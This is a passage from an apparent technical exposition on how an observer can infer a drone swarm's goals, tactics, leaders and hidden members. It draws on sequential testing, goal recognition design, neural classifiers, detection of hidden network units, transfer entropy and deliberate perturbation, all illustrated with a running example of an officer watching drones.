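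Lu and colleagues can recover the rule only at distances that occur between members of the group. If drones always stay between 20 and 50 metres apart, their record doesn't show what they would do at 5 metres. The simulated particles quickly settled into a crystal-like pattern, and recording them after that added little information. Many short recordings from different starting positions worked well, but a single recording was not enough, however long it lasted.

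The rule can also be read as a goal. Lu and colleagues note that under this equation, the group always moves in the direction that most quickly reduces a quantity U, the total of a score given to each pair of agents based on the distance between them. One could say that the agents want to reduce U, or that they want to be properly spaced. No recording can favour either description, because both refer to the same equation. This is why the method for swarms in the last section could return a reward for particles that had no goals.

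An observer can tell a rule from a goal only by comparing versions of the two that predict different behaviour under some conditions. Compare the rule "move straight towards distant neighbours" with the goal "get close to your neighbours by whatever route works". Over open ground, both produce the same flights. If a ridge separates two drones, a drone following the rule will press against it, but one pursuing the goal will fly around it, even if this takes it farther from its neighbour for a while. U then rises, which can't happen under the rule. Likewise, drones that home in on a radio signal behave like drones whose goal is to reach depot A until somebody moves the transmitter.

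A group can cope with new conditions without having a goal. The recovered rule worked for a group four times as large, and termites repair their mounds by following local cues. A sceptic can also add clauses to a rule after the fact, such as one about ridges. But a goal is the better hypothesis if it predicts all the detours in advance while the rule needs a new clause for every obstacle. Weather and breakdowns sometimes change conditions enough to test this, and otherwise the observer may have to change them.

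### Predictions that survive

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer can predict everything an agent does without knowing what it wants. The officer can use this by working out the answer to each practical question under every hypothesis that still fits the observations, and relying on the answer when it is the same under all of them.

The two drones each went to A on 80% of days, either because they preferred A and ignored each other or because they only wanted to share a depot. Suppose a lasting headwind now makes a trip to A worth one point less to drone 1. While drone 2 still goes to A on 80% of days, the advantage of A for drone 1 falls from 1.39 to 0.39 under both hypotheses, so the officer can expect it there on about 60% of days. Once drone 2 has had time to adjust, the hypotheses predict different behavior. If the drones ignore each other, drone 1 stays at 60% and drone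 2 at 80%. If they only want to share a depot, drone 2 begins to follow drone 1 to B, which gives drone 1 even less reason to visit A, and they end up going there on only about 6% and 12% of days.

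## How long an observer must watch

When two goals do lead to different behaviour, an observer who keeps watching can tell them apart, and the question is how soon. For the officer in the valley, this depends on how much evidence she needs and how quickly it arrives. Suppose she starts with even odds on depots A and B and wants to be 95% sure. That means odds of 19 to 1, or a log-likelihood ratio of ln 19, which is 2.94 nats (the unit for evidence measured in natural logarithms). Each drone moves towards its true destination with probability 0.6, so a move yields 0.081 nats on average:

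2.94 / 0.081 ≈ 36 moves

This takes about 36 steps if she watches one drone, and about 4 if she watches ten that move independently.

The starting odds have a fairly small effect on how long the observer must watch. If an informant had wrongly persuaded her that B was the target with probability 0.8, she would need about 53 moves instead of 36. The quality of the evidence matters much more. She would need about 9 moves if the drones moved towards their true destination 70% of the time, but about 147 if they did so 55% of the time. Halving the difference in behaviour between two goals roughly quadruples the wait.

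### When to stop watching

The figure of 36 is based on the average rate at which evidence accumulates, but the officer has to decide after each move whether to keep watching. Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test for this kind of decision during the Second World War. Let α be the acceptable probability of announcing A when the target is B, and β the acceptable probability of announcing B when the target is A. After each move, the officer adds its log-likelihood ratio to a running total. She announces A if the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α), B if it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), and otherwise keeps watching. With both error rates at 5%, the thresholds are 2.94 and −2.94.

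If A is the true target, the expected number of moves is approximately:

[(1 − β) ln((1 − β)/α) + β ln(β/(1 − α))] / D(A‖B)

The numerator is the average total when she stops, since she reaches the upper threshold with probability 1 − β and the lower one with probability β. Dividing it by the average gain per move gives the average number of moves, here about 33. This assumes that the total lands exactly on a threshold, but each move shifts it by 0.405. A surplus of seven moves towards A leaves her only 94.5% sure, so she has to wait for a surplus of eight. The exact average is therefore 37 moves, with an error rate of 3.8%.

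She could instead fix the number of moves in advance and go with the majority at the end. She would need 67 moves for an error rate of 5%, or 77 to match the 3.8% of Wald's test. Wald's sequential test is quicker on average because it stops early when the evidence is lopsided, and Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. But it doesn't limit how long any single watch lasts. About one in nine would last longer than 67 moves, which is a problem if the drones arrive after 50.

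A fixed-length test is the natural choice when the recording has already ended. Stein's lemma describes how its errors shrink. Suppose the officer accepts a 5% chance of missing an attack on A. As the number of moves n grows, the lowest achievable probability of announcing A when the target is B falls roughly as:

exp(−n D(A‖B))

In the long run, each extra move cuts this error by about 8%. The lemma gives only the rate, so it can't reliably estimate the error itself in a short record. After 100 moves, the expression equals 0.03%, while the true error is about 1%. If the observer wants both kinds of error to fall together, the rate drops to about 0.020 per move, a quarter of the KL divergence. For very small error rates, a fixed-length test therefore needs nearly four times as many moves as Wald's test.

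If the drones are only surveying the valley, Wald's test still stops, after 64 moves on average, and the officer wrongly announces one of the depots as their goal with 96% confidence. A watch of 64 moves is not long enough to make her suspect a mistake.

### Why ten drones may be worth only two

The four-step estimate for ten drones depends on their moves being independent. To see what happens when they are not, suppose the officer measures how far each drone drifts sideways at each step. The readings follow a bell curve, and the average drift differs between the two goals by 0.4 standard deviations, which again gives about 0.08 nats per reading. Let r be the correlation between any two drones' readings at the same step. If each reading has variance σ², the average of n of them has variance:

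σ² (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With independent readings, the variance would be σ²/n. So n correlated drones provide as much evidence as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between drones' readings is r = 0.5, ten drones give as much information as 1.8 independent drones, and a hundred give as much as 1.98. Adding more drones never raises this figure above 2, because half of the variance in each reading comes from something that pushes all the drones the same way, such as a gust of wind, and averaging over drones can't remove that half.

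Time can remove it, if each step brings a new gust. But time and drones also differ in another way. Suppose the route to both depots runs through the same pass, so that the first 15 steps look the same whatever the target. Extra drones can't shorten that part of the wait at all. The table gives the approximate number of steps the officer needs:

| Drones watched | Independent readings | Correlation of 0.5 | Independent readings, first 15 steps shared |
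|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 51 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 19 |
| 100 | 1 | 18 | 16 |

A steady crosswind is a bigger problem for the observer than gusts. If half the variance in her readings comes from a wind that blows throughout the watch, the readings from every drone at every step together give no more information than two independent readings, and she will never reach 95% confidence. The same applies to a radar with a constant bias, or to a detour that the whole group takes around a storm.

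Correlation can also help. Suppose an attack on A would send drone 1 to the left and drone 2 to the right, and an attack on B would do the reverse. The officer can subtract one reading from the other, which cancels the gust and leaves the difference that separates the two goals. With r = 0.5, the two drones then provide as much information as four independent ones. Correlation reduces the information from extra drones only when the goal shifts every drone's reading in the same direction, so the goal of a team that divides its work may be easier to infer than that of one that flies in a block.

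Watching for longer helps an observer tell candidate goals apart while the goals predict different behaviour and the observer's errors change from step to step. It doesn't help if no observation could distinguish the goals. A swarm may go through periods in which its movements give no information about its goal, and a hostile swarm may deliberately prolong these periods.

### Routes that two goals share

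For single agents, *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take before its behaviour rules out all goals but one. A sequence of actions is non-distinctive if it could begin an optimal plan for at least two different goals, and worst-case distinctiveness is the length of the longest such sequence.

*Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) adds coordinates to an earlier example of an airport hall with a gate in each far corner. A traveller starts at (2, 0), the gates are at (0, 4) and (4, 4), and she moves one square at a time, up, down or sideways. The shortest route to either gate takes six moves, four up and two to the side. She can make all four upward moves first, and an observer can't tell which gate she is heading for until she turns. The worst-case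 distinctiveness, which is the most moves she can make on a shortest route before revealing her goal, is therefore 4.

Checking every route is slow in a large environment, so Keren and colleagues turn the calculation into an ordinary planning problem. They imagine two travellers, one bound for each gate, and count each move the two make together as slightly less than a full move. The reduction is too small to justify a detour, so the joint plan with the lowest total keeps both travellers on shortest routes and together for as long as possible. The answer is the number of moves they make before parting. With more than two goals, one repeats this for each pair and takes the largest value.

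Once a complete record is longer than the worst-case distinctiveness, at most one goal fits it. If none fits, the traveller isn't taking a shortest route to any gate on the list. Wald's test offers no such check. A typical traveller may reveal her goal much sooner than the worst case. There are fifteen shortest routes to each gate, and only one of them begins with four upward moves. If she picks among the fifteen at random, she makes 1.3 uninformative moves on average.

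The measure originally assumed that agents act optimally, that their actions have predictable results, and that the observer sees everything. Even small departures from optimality can change it considerably. If travellers may waste up to four moves, one could wander for eight moves and still reach either gate within her limit, so the value doubles. Keren, Gal and Karpas describe versions for suboptimal agents and for actions with uncertain results in their 2020 survey *Goal Recognition Design*. If a step to the right might be a slip, it no longer proves that the traveller wants the right-hand gate, and the measure becomes the largest expected cost she can incur before revealing her goal. Another version weights each goal by its prior probability. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) drops the assumption of optimal behaviour, and its experiments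 include human subjects.

Hiding a few actions can lengthen the observer's wait more than wandering does. *Goal Recognition Design with Non-Observable Actions* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2016) gives the example of a truck that carries parcels between three depots and has two possible delivery jobs. Both jobs begin with loading the same parcel, and an observer who sees everything can tell them apart at the next action, so the value is 1. If a roof covers the loading bays, she sees only the truck's movements. Both jobs take the truck from the first depot to the second and then to the third, so she can't tell them apart until after it reaches the third depot, where one job ends and the other requires a return trip to the first.

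The value rises from 1 to 8, because the truck can complete all eight actions of the first job without the observer knowing which job it was. If the truck is doing the second job, its return trip reveals this after five actions. If the truck stays at the third depot, the observer can't tell which job it has, because it may have finished or may still be unloading before the return trip. Waiting therefore settles the question here only if the truck has the second job. A sensor on a single parcel brings the value back to 1. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2016) also adapted the measure to sensors that are noisy as well as incomplete.

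### What the measure would mean for a team

Nobody seems to have published a version of worst-case distinctiveness for teams. The two travellers in the calculation above are a mathematical device for comparing one agent's goals. Keren and Yeoh (2019), in a tutorial also called *Goal Recognition Design*, describe recognition with several agents as "an interesting extension" but do not pursue it.

One could call a joint trajectory non-distinctive if it could be the start of optimal joint plans under two different hypotheses about the teams and their goals. The longest an observer might have to watch could then be defined as the length, in steps, of the longest non-distinctive trajectory. Steps seem a better unit than individual moves because the observer has to infer the goals before the agents arrive.

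This worst-case definition misses what is usually the main benefit of watching a group, that someone is likely to reveal the goal early. Suppose ten travellers enter the airport together, all bound for the same gate. The worst case is still 4 uninformative steps, since all ten could walk straight up the hall. But if each chooses a shortest route at random, there is a 98% chance that at least one of them turns on the first step, and the average number of uninformative steps falls from 1.3 to about 0.02. If nine of them follow a leader, the average is 1.3 again. For a team, an average would probably be more useful.

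Team membership can also be hard to infer. Two travellers who walk to the same gate may be colleagues or strangers, and if the gate doesn't require them to cooperate, their best routes are the same either way. The worst-case distinctiveness of the whole problem is then the full length of the journey, even if both travellers reveal their gate at the first step. It would make sense to define separate values for goals and teams. Observers may also need the two answers at different times, and the recogniser built by Thomas and colleagues typically identified the teams several steps before it identified both goals.

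### Recognising a swarm's tactics

How much can an observer learn from a real swarm in a short time? The best evidence comes from simulation, and it concerns tactics. Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues (2024), in *Swarm Characteristics Classification Using Neural Networks*, simulated ten attackers chasing ten unarmed defenders, which each flew in a straight line at a constant speed. The attackers used one of four tactics, depending on whether they could communicate and how they steered:

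| | Steer towards the target's current position | Steer towards a point where they can intercept it |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot communicate, so each picks a nearby target | Greedy | Greedy+ |
| Communicate and divide the targets among themselves | Auction | Auction+ |

The researchers generated 4,800 engagements, split equally among the tactics, and set aside 1,200 for testing. They gave neural networks the position and velocity of every attacker at each time step, but no data on the defenders. Engagements lasted 133 steps on average. The networks received either the first 20 steps or the first 58, the length of the shortest engagement.

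The best network reached 97% accuracy from 20 steps, compared with 25% for guessing. All the networks except one poor design scored at least 90%. A random forest, a simpler method that combines many decision trees, scored 84%. Extending the window to 58 steps improved the accuracy of nine configurations, but by less than 4%. Peltier and colleagues reasonably suggest that a defender may prefer the quicker answer.

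The short window may work partly because it covers the start of the attack. The networks relied on velocities and performed as well without positions. The steps at which the swarm's acceleration changed were the most informative. The attackers started from rest and took about ten steps to reach full speed, so an observer of the first 20 steps sees them choose their targets and turn towards them. An observer who first saw them at cruising speed might need much longer. Peltier and colleagues picked the 20-step window because a simple network had done noticeably well at that length in a preliminary test, so it is not necessarily a general minimum.

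They expected later steps to be less informative. As fewer defenders survive, attackers that communicate begin to share targets, and their flight looks more like that of attackers that can't communicate. An observer who gave every step equal weight could lose accuracy by watching to the end.

At the highest noise level tested, 50%, accuracy fell to 80%, and the most basic type of network did much worse. These networks saw 58 steps, so the result doesn't show how well an observer would do with 20 noisy ones. "50% noise" means a typical error of 20 distance units in each position, when the swarms started about 57 apart, and of half a typical attacker's speed in each component of velocity. The result is impressive given errors this large, but the errors were independent from one reading to the next, so averaging over 58 steps reduces a velocity error of 0.5 to about 0.07. A radar with a constant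 bias would be a harder test, because averaging would not remove the bias. Noise mainly affected the networks' ability to recognise how the attackers steered, because the two steering methods produce similar velocities. It had little effect on recognising communication.

The team also simulated swarms of 25, 50, 75 and 100 on each side, again with the longer window. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved. It was already close to 100% with ten attackers, so one can't tell how much evidence each additional attacker provided.

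Several assumptions made the task easier. All attackers used the same tactic throughout. The observer had complete trajectories and never confused two attackers whose paths crossed. The tactic was always one of the four in the training data. A network of this kind divides its confidence among only the tactics it was trained on, so it would also give a fifth tactic one of those four labels. All the data were simulated, because the researchers found records of only about ten suitable engagements from a real competition. In *Swarm Characteristic Classification using Robust Neural Networks with Optimized Controllable Inputs*, Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues (2025) trained networks on more varied conditions, with between 1 and 15 defenders and five patterns of defender movement, but still assumed complete trajectories and a single unchanging tactic. Their noise experiment used 50 steps instead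 of 20.

The attackers also had the same goal in every engagement, which was to destroy the defenders, and the four tactics were ways of doing so. An officer with such a network could learn within 20 steps that the drones were communicating and still not know which depot they would attack.

### If the goal changes during the watch

Both Wald's test and worst-case distinctiveness assume that the goal stays the same. If it changes, old evidence delays recognition of the new goal. Suppose the drones head for A for 100 moves and then switch to B. At the switch, the officer's total is about 8.1 nats in favour of A. If she keeps adding to it, the new evidence has to cancel those 8.1 nats and then build up 2.94 nats for B, which takes about 136 moves instead of the 36 she would have needed if she had started from zero at the switch.

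The statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. The officer keeps a running score of the evidence for B over A, but resets it to zero whenever it turns negative, so that evidence for A never accumulates. She announces a change when the score reaches a threshold. With a threshold equal to ten surplus moves towards B, she detects a switch after about 40 moves on average, but she also raises a false alarm about every 800 moves while the drones are still heading for A. Raising the threshold to 18 surplus moves doubles the delay to 80 moves but reduces false alarms to about one every 22,000 moves. She can no longer promise an overall error rate of 5%, because a false alarm is certain if she watches for long enough.

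It is also possible for only part of a swarm to change its goal. If five drones switch to B and five carry on to A, their moves cancel out and the combined score stops growing in either direction. The officer could keep a separate score for each drone, but each score would include only one new move per step, and detecting the switch would take about 40 steps instead of 4. Peltier and colleagues suggest that networks could detect a change of tactic by classifying a series of very short windows, or by producing a new output at every step, but leave this to future work.

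Observing extra drones helps most when goals are short-lived. If a drone switches to a new depot every 20 steps, an officer who watches only that drone usually can't identify its target before the next switch, however many hours she spends. If ten drones switch to each new depot together but otherwise move independently, she can often identify the target within about four steps, leaving sixteen to act.

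## What can be learned from seeing only some of the agents

The officer may have all the time she needs and still see only three of a hundred drones, because the rest are behind a ridge. Whether three are enough depends on what she wants to know. If the swarm is circling, nearly every drone has to keep turning, so a few may reveal the formation. But if only five drones have been given the destination, the three she can see probably don't include any of them.

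### Recognising a formation from a few members

Brown and Goodrich (2014), in *Limited Bandwidth Recognition of Collective Behaviors in Bio-Inspired Swarms*, asked how an operator could tell what a robot swarm is doing without hearing from every robot. They simulated 100 agents that steer away from very close neighbours, match the headings of those a little farther off, and move towards more distant ones. Depending on how the agents start out, these rules produce either a flock, which travels in one direction, or a torus, a ring of agents circling a nearly fixed centre. Brown and Goodrich chose a setting that made the two about equally likely, so prior probabilities would not help tell them apart.

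Their classifier uses two facts about each sampled agent: how fast it is turning and how many neighbours it is responding to. Agents in a flock pack tightly, whereas a torus has a hole in the middle. In swarms of 200, an agent had 47 neighbours on average in a flock and 19 in a torus. The classifier treats the readings as independent and picks the behaviour *b* with the highest value of:

P(b) × the product, over all sampled agents, of P(neighbours | b) × P(turning rate | b)

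In 100 test runs from random starting positions, the swarm ended in a flock 47 times and a torus 53 times. After the formation had 90 seconds to settle, sampling a single agent was enough to identify it with high accuracy. This works because both formations are attractors, arrangements that the swarm tends to return to after a disturbance. The same stability makes them useful to the swarm's owner.

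The classifier did extremely badly after 5 seconds. Many swarms first stretched out like a flock and then flipped into a torus, while true flocks were at first so elongated that their members had few neighbours, as in a torus. The classifier also had difficulty with a noisier model, published by the biologist Iain Couzin and colleagues in 2002, in which the torus has no large hole. With that model, high accuracy required more than ten agents and several readings from each, and most of the errors were flocks mistaken for tori. Accuracy was lower still when the swarm could also form a disordered cluster.

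The officer can measure how fast a visible drone is turning, but she can't count its neighbours behind the ridge. Brown and Goodrich's agents count their own neighbours, so their results apply more directly to a swarm's operator than to an outsider. *SyncSBC* (2026) goes further and has each robot infer the whole swarm's behaviour from its own sensor history.

An outsider could more easily use the method in *Classifying Swarm Behavior via Compressive Subspace Learning* (Berger, Seversky and Brown, 2016), which needs only the positions and velocities of the visible agents. It represents a swarm's motion as a grid of arrows. For each behaviour, it learns a small set of basic arrow patterns that can be mixed in different proportions to reproduce the motion in the training data. It then finds the mixture for each behaviour that best fits the visible agents and compares the remaining errors. This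 comparison is meaningful only if enough agents are visible. In two dimensions each agent supplies two numbers, so a behaviour with eight basic patterns can usually fit any four agents perfectly, and testing it takes at least five.

Berger and colleagues report that the 2014 classifier has low to middling accuracy while a formation is still emerging, and that theirs does better from small samples both during that stage and afterward. Their data include films of real fish, golden shiners in schools of 30 to 300. But their method must also estimate how far the unseen part of the group extends, because the same direction of motion can indicate different things at the edge of a ring and in the middle of a flock.

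The officer cannot infer the swarm's goal from its formation alone, because a flock looks much the same whether it is flying to A or to B. Recognising the formation does help her judge how far she can generalise from the drones she sees. If the three visible drones belong to a flock, the other 97 are probably heading the same way. In a torus, however, the drones' headings at any moment are almost no help in predicting where the swarm will go next.

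### Counting the agents out of sight

The officer may not know that there are 97 others. Haehne, Casadiego and colleagues estimate the number of hidden units in a network from their effect on the movements of the visible ones in *Detecting Hidden Units and Network Size from Perceptible Dynamics* (2019).

Suppose drone 2 hovers behind the ridge, and drone 1 halves its distance from drone 2 every second. The officer records drone 1's position along the valley on three occasions, with a different pair of starting positions for the two drones each time:

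| Time | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 second | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 seconds | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The third column equals the first plus twice the second. Any further run would also be a combination of the first two, because each run depends on only two numbers, the starting positions of the two drones. The rank of the table, the largest number of columns that aren't combinations of one another, is therefore 2. The visible drone accounts for one of these, so there must be one hidden drone. The officer can work this out without knowing where the hidden drone was or what rule drone 1 was following.

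In general, each visible unit's reading at time t is a weighted sum of the starting values of all N units:

yᵢ(t) = θᵢ₁(t) x₁(0) + … + θᵢₙ(t) x_N(0)

The weights θ and most of the starting values are unknown, but the rank of the table can't exceed N. With enough readings in each run, the rank normally rises by one with every new run until it reaches N, and then stops. Subtracting the number of visible units from N gives the number of hidden ones. An observer needs at least 101 runs to find out that a network has 100 units.

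Noise makes every column slightly different from any combination of the others, so the rank would keep rising. Haehne and colleagues instead calculate the table's singular values, which measure how much of the data lies in each independent direction, and look for the largest proportional drop. The values before the drop come from real units, and the rest come from noise. In noise-free simulations of 100-unit linear networks, the method was reliable when about 10% of the units were visible. It also worked for oscillating and chaotic networks, and for simulated biochemical networks with some noise, where it could find the exact number of units given more runs.

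Haehne and colleagues say that the method may fail if noise dominates, if too few units are visible, or if all the visible units belong to one tightly connected part of the network. The runs must also stay close enough together for the weighted sum to be a good approximation. The officer's main obstacle is the number of runs, because a swarm that crosses the valley once gives her only one. The rank counts variables rather than agents, so a drone with both a position and a velocity may count more than once.

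There is a more basic limit, which Porfiri (2020), in *Validity and limitations of the detection matrix to determine hidden units*, derives from control theory. Hidden units add to the rank only if they leave separate traces. Put drone 1 between two hidden drones, 2 and 3, and let each drone continually adjust its position towards those it is linked to. Drone 1's position is then:

x₁(t) = ⅓(1 + 2e⁻³ᵗ) x₁(0) + ⅓(1 − e⁻³ᵗ)(x₂(0) + x₃(0))

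The two hidden drones affect the data only through their sum, so the rank is 2 however many runs the officer records, and she counts one hidden drone instead of two. She would get the right answer if she could watch drone 2 instead, or if drone 1 responded more strongly to one neighbour than to the other. Porfiri shows that the rank measures the size of the observable part of the network, the part whose state one could in principle compute from the visible units.

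This matters most when one agent is linked to many similar ones. In a star of 100 such units, an observer who sees only the centre gets a rank of 2, the same as for a star of 1,000. To count all 100 units, she would have to see at least 98 of the 99 outer ones. In Porfiri's simulations of random networks, fewer than 10% of the units were enough if all had similar numbers of links, but nearly all of them were needed if the network had a few large hubs. The officer should therefore treat the rank as a lower limit on the size of the swarm. A hidden drone has no effect on the observed data if no visible drone responds to it, even indirectly.

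Another approach is to fit models with different numbers of hidden units and choose the best after penalising complexity. *Data-driven inference of hidden nodes in networks* (2019) applied this to recordings of real neurons. Adding hidden neurons kept improving the fit to the visible ones, but the model with four scored best after the penalty. The paper's simulated test used 40,000 time steps with 60 of 100 units visible, which is far more data than the officer can expect to have.

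### When only a few members know the way

How large a share of a group has to know the destination? Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2005), in *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move*, studied this with a model in which nobody signals and nobody can tell who is informed. Each member turns away from neighbours that are too close. If there are none, it moves towards its other neighbours and aligns with them. An informed member also has a preferred direction, g, and combines it with the direction d that its neighbours give it:

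new direction = d + ωg, rescaled to length 1

The weight ω sets how much the preference counts. With ω = 0.5, an informed member whose neighbours draw it north but who prefers east will head about 27 degrees east of north. This bias is modest, but it can gradually turn the whole group because the uninformed members have no preference to oppose it.

Accuracy rose steeply with the share of informed members and then levelled off. Larger groups needed a smaller share to reach a given accuracy. Couzin and colleagues compare this with honeybee swarms, in which about 5% of the bees can guide the rest to a new nest. In simulated groups of 50, the strength of the informed members' preference (ω) made a large difference when five members were informed, but little when one, ten or twenty-five were. With five informed, a stronger preference made the group more accurate but also more likely to break up.

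They also gave informed members conflicting preferences. When five members of a group of 100 preferred one direction and five preferred another, the group took the average if the two directions were close together, and chose one at random if they were far apart. With six against five, the group usually chose the majority's direction when the two were far enough apart. A swarm flying towards a point between the two depots might therefore contain two factions, neither of which has that point as its goal.

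An observer who samples the group at random can easily miss everybody who knows the way. If m of n agents are informed, the probability that a sample of k includes none of them is:

C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from n. This gives:

| Agents in the group | Informed | Chance that a sample of ten misses them all | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
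|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 31% | 22 |
| 100 | 5 | 58% | 45 |
| 200 | 5 | 77% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 60% | 57 |

If the informed share stays at 5% as the group grows, a sample of about 57 agents is enough for a very large group. But if the number of informed agents stays at five, the observer has to see about 45% of the group, whatever its size. Since larger groups can manage with a smaller informed share, a sample that was adequate for a small swarm may be inadequate for a large one.

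The sample need not be random. Couzin and colleagues found that informed members tend to be near the front. If a swarm of 100 drones has five informed members, all in the front half, ten drones chosen at random from that half have a 31% chance of including none of them, compared with 58% for ten chosen from the whole swarm. A sample taken only from the rear half would include none of them.

Missing the informed drones often does no harm. Once they have turned the swarm towards A, the officer can read the direction from any of the other 95. Missing them matters if she looks before the swarm has turned, or if they know about a later turn towards B. Missing them also distorts any attempt to recover rewards. The 95 followers' behaviour fits a reward for staying close to other drones, regardless of any depot, so an officer who sampled only followers could conclude that the swarm has no destination.

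Even a sample that includes an informed drone doesn't come with a label, so the officer needs some way to tell leaders from followers.

### Inferring leaders from who turns first

If one bird regularly changes direction and another makes the same change a moment later, the first may be leading. Nagy, Ákos and colleagues (2010), in *Hierarchical group dynamics in pigeon flocks*, put satellite loggers on homing pigeons and recorded 15 flights by flocks of up to ten. For each pair of birds they calculated:

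C(τ) = the average over time of vᵢ(t) · vⱼ(t + τ)

Here vᵢ(t) is bird i's flight direction at time t. The product is 1 when the two directions are the same and −1 when they are opposite. If C is highest at a delay τ of 0.4 seconds, bird j tends to fly in the direction bird i flew 0.4 seconds earlier.

About 63% of the pairs had a clear leader, and the average delay was 0.37 seconds. Only three flights contained a loop, in which A leads B, B leads C and C leads A, so most flocks had a consistent hierarchy. Leaders usually flew near the front. The loggers took a reading every 0.2 seconds, so the average delay was shorter than two sampling intervals, although Nagy and colleagues fitted smooth curves between the readings. In *Reciprocal relationships in collective flights of homing pigeons*, Xu, Dieck Kattas and Small (2011) analysed the same data and found a more egalitarian arrangement alongside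 the hierarchy. The most common delay was close to zero, which they interpret as two birds responding to each other.

A leader in this sense need not know the way. Nagy and colleagues had each bird fly home alone once, and the link between leadership and efficient navigation was inconclusive, with a result that depended on whether they included one bird that took a very long route. *Robustness of flight leadership relations in pigeons* (2016) tested the link by giving some birds extra solo training. They became better navigators, but this did not reliably raise their rank in the flock. An officer who finds the drone that turns first may have found only the one with the quickest reactions. (A hostile swarm may also be built so that its leader doesn't stand out.)

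Transfer entropy looks for influence of any form, where correlation detects only a simple tendency to copy. It measures how much X's past improves a prediction of Y beyond what Y's own past provides:

T(X → Y) = H(Y now | Y's past) − H(Y now | Y's past and X's past)

H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty in bits. If drone 1 turns left or right at random every second and drone 2 copies each turn one second later, drone 2's past doesn't help predict its next turn, but drone 1's past predicts it exactly. The transfer entropy from drone 1 to drone 2 is therefore 1 bit.

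The same figures can arise when neither drone influences the other. Suppose a third drone, hidden behind the ridge, chooses the turns, and drone 1 copies each turn after one second and drone 2 after two. The officer sees drone 2 repeat each of drone 1's turns a second later, and drone 1 appears to be the leader by both correlation delay and transfer entropy. A gust that reaches one drone before the other can have a similar effect.

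If X influences Z and Z influences Y, the transfer entropy from X to Y is positive even though X never acts on Y directly (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015, *Information Flows?*). This hardly matters to an officer who wants to know where the swarm's decisions originate, but it would mislead one choosing which radio link to jam.

Their main objection is that pairwise transfer entropy can miss joint influence. Imagine that drones 1 and 2 each turn left or right at random, and that drone 3 then turns left if they turned different ways and right if they turned the same way. Knowing only drone 1's turn doesn't help predict drone 3's, and neither does knowing only drone 2's, so the transfer entropy from each to drone 3 is zero. Yet the two turns together determine drone 3's. An observer who examines the drones only in pairs will therefore conclude that no drone leads drone 3.

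One remedy is causation entropy, which adds the past of a third agent to both sides of the comparison. It correctly falls to zero when Z relays X's influence, and it detects the joint influence on drone 3. It would also expose a common cause if the observer can see it. But the observer can seldom include every agent at once, because the number of combinations to estimate grows exponentially with the number of agents. With headings sorted into eight directions, predicting one pigeon's next heading from the current headings of ten birds involves 8¹¹ combinations, or about 8.6 billion, far more than the 580,000 data points Nagy and colleagues collected in total.

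Sattari, Basak and colleagues (2020), in *Modes of information flow in collective cohesion*, offer a remedy that needs data on only two agents. They separate the information that comes from X alone, which they call intrinsic, from information that appears only when X and Y are known together. To estimate the intrinsic part, they let the prediction use a blurred version of Y's present state and choose the blurring that makes X look least informative. Suppose drone 1 flashes a light at random half the time, and drone 2 changes direction whenever drone 1 flashes. The flash predicts drone 2's new direction only for somebody who knows the old one. The transfer entropy from drone 1 to drone 2 is therefore a full bit, but the intrinsic part is zero. The distinction is useful, but the officer should be careful with it, because drone 1 does control when drone 2 turns.

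Neither remedy solves the problem of the drone behind the ridge. Sattari and colleagues acknowledge that measures of this kind can't establish causes without accounting for hidden variables. In the ridge example, the record of the two visible drones is exactly what it would be if drone 2 were copying drone 1, so the intrinsic information from drone 1 to drone 2 is still a full bit, and no calculation on that record can separate the two cases. The officer would have to see the third drone, or make drone 1 alone turn and check whether drone 2 follows a second later.

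## Disturbing a group to learn more about it

An officer who can make drone 1 turn doesn't have to wait for the drones to do something informative. This helps most when the group is moving steadily, because it can fly that way for hours without revealing how its members stay together.

Suppose a drone that strays from its place in the formation returns at a rate k, so that after t seconds its distance from that place is:

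x(t) = x₀ e⁻ᵏᵗ

Here x₀ is how far the drone strayed from its place. While the drone is in its place, x₀ is zero, and so is x(t), whatever the value of k. If a gust pushes it 10 metres out, it will still be 3.7 metres out after 4 seconds if k is 0.25, but only 1.4 metres out if k is 0.5. An observer could not have told which value was correct from any record made before the push.

### Five drones, an unseen leader and an intruder

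Gong, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Partial Observability Analysis of an Adversarial Swarm Model*, simulated an observer who wants to know how a swarm coordinates. Five followers respond to one another and to a virtual leader, a moving reference point that the observer can't see. Two agents at distance r attract each other with a force of:

f(r) = α(1/r − d₀/r²) if r is less than d₁, and 0 otherwise

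A negative force repels. The preferred spacing, d₀, is the distance at which attraction turns into repulsion, and d₁ is the range beyond which agents ignore each other. The gain, α, sets the strength of the force. Each follower also adjusts its velocity to match the leader's, at a rate set by the damping, K. In the simulation, α was 150, d₀ was 100 metres, d₁ was 200 metres and K was 1. The observer knows none of these values, but she sees every follower's position and velocity.

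Left alone, the followers settle into a pentagon, each 79 metres from the leader, and fly in a straight line at 10 metres per second. The forces on each follower then cancel, and would still cancel if α were doubled. Damping has no effect because every follower already matches the leader's velocity. No two followers are more than 151 metres apart, so a range of 200 metres produces the same flight as a range of 300. Only the preferred spacing affects this flight, because the pentagon grows in proportion to it.

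To measure this, Gong and colleagues raise and lower each unknown slightly, simulate 100 seconds of flight, and record how much the followers' paths change. They put the results in a table called the observability Gramian, where each entry is the sum over time of the product of two unknowns' effects. From this table they calculate an unobservability index for each unknown, which is the largest error in the unknown that a given error in the record could hide, divided by the error in the record. A smaller index means the observer can estimate the unknown more accurately.

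For the drone that strayed from its place, k is the only unknown, so the Gramian is a single number:

G = ∫ t² x₀² e⁻²ᵏᵗ dt = x₀² / (4k³)

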